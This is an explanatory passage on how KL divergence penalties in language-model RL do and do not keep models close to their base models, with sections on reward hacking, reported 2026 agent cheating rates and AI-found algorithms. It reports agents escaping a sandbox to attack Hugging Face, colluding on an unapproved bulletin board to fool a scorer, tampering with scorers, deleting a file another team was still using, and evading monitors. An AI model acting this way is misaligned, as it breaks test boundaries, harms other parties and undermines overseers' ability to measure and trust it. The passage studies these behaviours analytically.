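| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | varies by subject, weak or none for mathematics | different subjects benefit from different strengths |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai, 2026) | none | faster improvement |
| Kimi K2 to K3 (Moonshot AI, 2025–2026) | none | none given in the lecture |
| TMax (Ivison, Lambert and others, 2026) | none | a small penalty lowered reward |

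Values of β for learned and checked rewards aren't directly comparable, because a checked answer usually scores 0 or 1, while a reward model's scores can have any scale.

DeepSeek-R1 was trained with a divergence penalty, but one too weak to meaningfully cap what the best policy may do. At β = 0.001 and a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct answer by e^1,000, a number with 435 digits. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model every 400 steps when it trained R1-Zero, the version that went straight from the base model to RL. A penalty this weak can still affect the course of training.

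DAPO and Magistral drop the penalty partly because the policy drifts a long way with or without it. This suggests that a weak penalty is useless, but it doesn't show what a strong one would do. In a more direct test for TMax, a recipe for agents that work through a computer's command line, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, and the developers chose the higher reward. Lambert also shows a run on OLMo 2, an earlier Ai2 model with 7 billion parameters, trained from the base model with no penalty (β = 0). Over about a million episodes, its reward climbed, while its divergence from the reference model rose and then fluctuated without growing out of control.

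### Why the kind of reward matters

Developers' practices differ mainly because unfamiliar responses can get undeserved high scores from a reward model but not from a reliable checker. Mittal and colleagues associate the ordinary KL penalty with tasks that have no checkable answer and whose rewards can be hacked, though they note that some large training recipes for reasoning also use it.

DeepSeek-R1's developers used both kinds of reward, but they added rewards from preference models only for the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last stage of RL, because longer training on those rewards led to reward hacking. This time limit helped limit reward hacking, as a stronger KL penalty might have. That fits the finding of Gao, Schulman and Hilton that a KL penalty acted much like stopping early.

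Lambert claims only that verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimization than reward models. Checkers can still fail, since a program's tests may miss a case and an agent with access to a computer may be able to change them. The case for dropping the penalty is therefore weaker for training agents than for training on mathematics problems with known answers.

Developers who train agents also worry about divergence from the policy that generated the samples, whereas the KL penalty measures divergence from the starting model. In large training systems, one piece of software generates the responses and another updates the weights, and the two can compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. A long task may also begin under one version of the policy and finish under a later one. In TMax, where this divergence was the urgent problem, Lambert reports that training was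 stable when tasks took fewer than 5 turns and became less stable beyond 10.

Several 2026 recipes respond by ignoring tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two systems. Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO) does this with an estimate of total variation, which for a single sampled token is the difference between its two probabilities. PPO's clipping uses their ratio. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.0005, the ratio is 5, far outside PPO's usual band of 0.8 to 1.2, but the difference is only 0.0004. If it falls from 0.9 to 0.75, the ratio is 0.83, which is inside the band, though the difference is 0.15. A rule based on differences therefore restricts increases in rare tokens' probabilities much less. That should help fine-tuning discover new behaviors, good or bad, although the developers adopted such rules for stability.

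### Does closeness to human text prevent bizarre solutions?

People who work on AI safety have long worried that a powerful optimizer will achieve its goal in a way nobody intended. An optimizer told to get someone out of a burning building might blow the building up, because the explosion would throw the person clear. Game-playing systems of the 2010s often found unintended solutions like this, and language models seem to find them less often.

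One hopeful explanation is that RL keeps a language model close to a base model that learned from people. Suppose training rewards carrying the person out through the front door and penalizes leaving them inside. Methods that limit changes to the policy mostly shift probability from leaving the person inside to carrying them out. The model wouldn't try explosives, even if it predicted a high reward, unless something similar had already succeeded in training. If this is right, the methods developers adopted to stabilize training also make models somewhat safer.

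The main objection is that a KL penalty constrains wording more than strategy. It discourages gibberish, but a model can still write several paragraphs of excellent prose that lead up to a decision to cheat. A string of 200 tokens, each with a probability of one in a thousand under the reference model, adds 1,382 nats. If the reference model decides to cheat once in a thousand runs, a policy that always does so adds 6.9 nats, and the text that follows can be ordinary. The penalty is two hundred times as large for the gibberish, which is less dangerous. Cohen and colleagues' silent teacher, with its budget of 10 or 20 nats, is an experimental example of a change in strategy that adds little divergence.

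*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a July 2026 case in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Bulletin board messages are ordinary text, so a measure of how likely each sentence is would barely reflect the strange purpose these ones served.

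When a recipe has no divergence penalty, the language model's starting point may be what keeps its behavior sensible, since even unpenalized RL tends to stay fairly close to it. But that protection lasts only until the model samples a strange strategy that earns a reward. This is more likely to happen with agents that attempt long tasks, where they have many chances to try something odd, than with a model answering one question at a time.

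### Cheating by released models

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It measures the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one run that Faisal describes, an agent told to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

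The table combines rates from the tracker and from Faisal's account of it.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
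| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences mean little, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be noise.

The cheating rates in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, don't show whether missing divergence penalties are to blame. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, and Z.ai and Moonshot have published training recipes without a penalty. But the two worst models and the best ones are all closed, so outsiders can't compare their penalties. Rates also differ widely within one company. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, and Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. The models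 differ in size, training tasks and safety training, and possibly in the penalty.

A penalty of ordinary strength would be unlikely to produce a gap like this anyway. In a single scenario, a policy that cheats 62.8% of the time can be as little as 2.4 nats from one that cheats 0.8% of the time. At β = 0.05, that divergence would subtract 0.12 from the objective, so if cheating reliably earned a reward of 1 where honest work failed, the added reward would easily outweigh the penalty.

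The behavior rewarded during training seems a likelier cause. Faisal cites August 2026 research from Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously elsewhere. If a training task rewards cheating, a model that stays close to its base model can still learn to cheat, because people cheat and write about it. These rates are therefore poor evidence about discovery. They measure how common a behavior is, and most of these cheats were probably well within the base models' abilities. Comparable tests of the base models would help show how much training added.

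Measured rates can also understate cheating. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an agent as cheating when it leaves the permitted scope of a test or breaks an explicit rule, and uses an automated monitor to review the agent's reasoning and actions. The institute treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. Any such monitor could underestimate cheating by a model that is better at hiding it.

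### New mathematics

A set of results in the theory of algorithms from the fall of 2026 is a useful counterpart to the cheating rates. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refutes two hypotheses on which researchers had built a large body of work. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, which takes about n³ steps. According to the hypotheses, no algorithm could lower either exponent. The new algorithms lower them to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

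For a list of a million numbers, the smaller exponent alone saves about 1% of the steps, which is negligible in practice. The theoretical gain is large because researchers had linked many other problems to these two to argue that those other problems were hard, and many of the same links now make them easier.

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, found the central algorithm. An Anthropic employee had given an internal research version of Claude some open problems in cryptography, including checking and improving constructions that assume a related problem is hard. The model instead found an algorithm that undermines that assumption, first for typical inputs and then for all inputs. The session ran without human input and used 16 million output tokens. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified, strengthened and extended the result, and Claude verified the main theorems in Lean, a language for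 computer-checked proofs.

The algorithm modifies a method for multiplying matrices that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which uses an identity found by Arnold Schönhage. It carries out only the operations needed for the entries the problem requires. Alman and Vassilevska Williams, two leading specialists, had tried similar approaches with other identities, without success. The algorithm is therefore a new combination of known parts, the same broad kind of novelty that RL produced most readily in the purpose-built tasks.

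Fischer (2026), in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, disproves another hypothesis, which held that finding a group of k fully connected points in a hypergraph (a network in which a single edge can join three or more points) takes essentially as long as trying every group. Fischer reports that a faster algorithm came out of a long chat with an OpenAI model and that Claude Opus 5.5 refined it, and describes the human input as minimal in both cases. *Finding Hypercliques Faster Than Brute Force* (2026) also gives an algorithm faster than exhaustive search, but its researchers proposed the algebraic approach to ChatGPT 6 Pro, which then obtained the main result "with a little encouragement". Choosing the approach may have been much of the work, so the credit is harder to divide.

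In these cases, systems that began as predictors of existing text reached correct results that nobody had published, so starting from a base model doesn't confine a system to what people already know. The cases don't settle whether the base model could have produced the same proofs with enough attempts.

The methodology note on 3SUM describes the session but not how Anthropic trained the model, so readers can't tell from the result whether a penalty was in force. They also can't separate what the model learned in training from what it worked out during the session. Sixteen million tokens is about 500 responses of 32,000 tokens each, but later work could build on earlier work, unlike in independent samples.

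Suppose a proof needs 40 key steps, and a base model gets each one right 20% of the time while the trained model manages 80%. In a single attempt, the trained model completes the proof about once in 7,500 tries, and the base model about once in 10²⁸. If both can check each step and retry it before moving on, the trained model needs about 50 tries at individual steps and the base model about 200, only four times as many. Real proofs rarely allow such clean checks, and a base model might not be able to sustain a long session at all, so the true difference could lie anywhere between these extremes.

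Published successes are also a selected sample. The 3SUM paper describes one session that worked and does not report how many others failed on this problem or similar ones. To measure what training contributed, Anthropic would have to give the same cryptography problems, tools and token budget to the base model and to versions trained with different penalties, then count both failures and successes.
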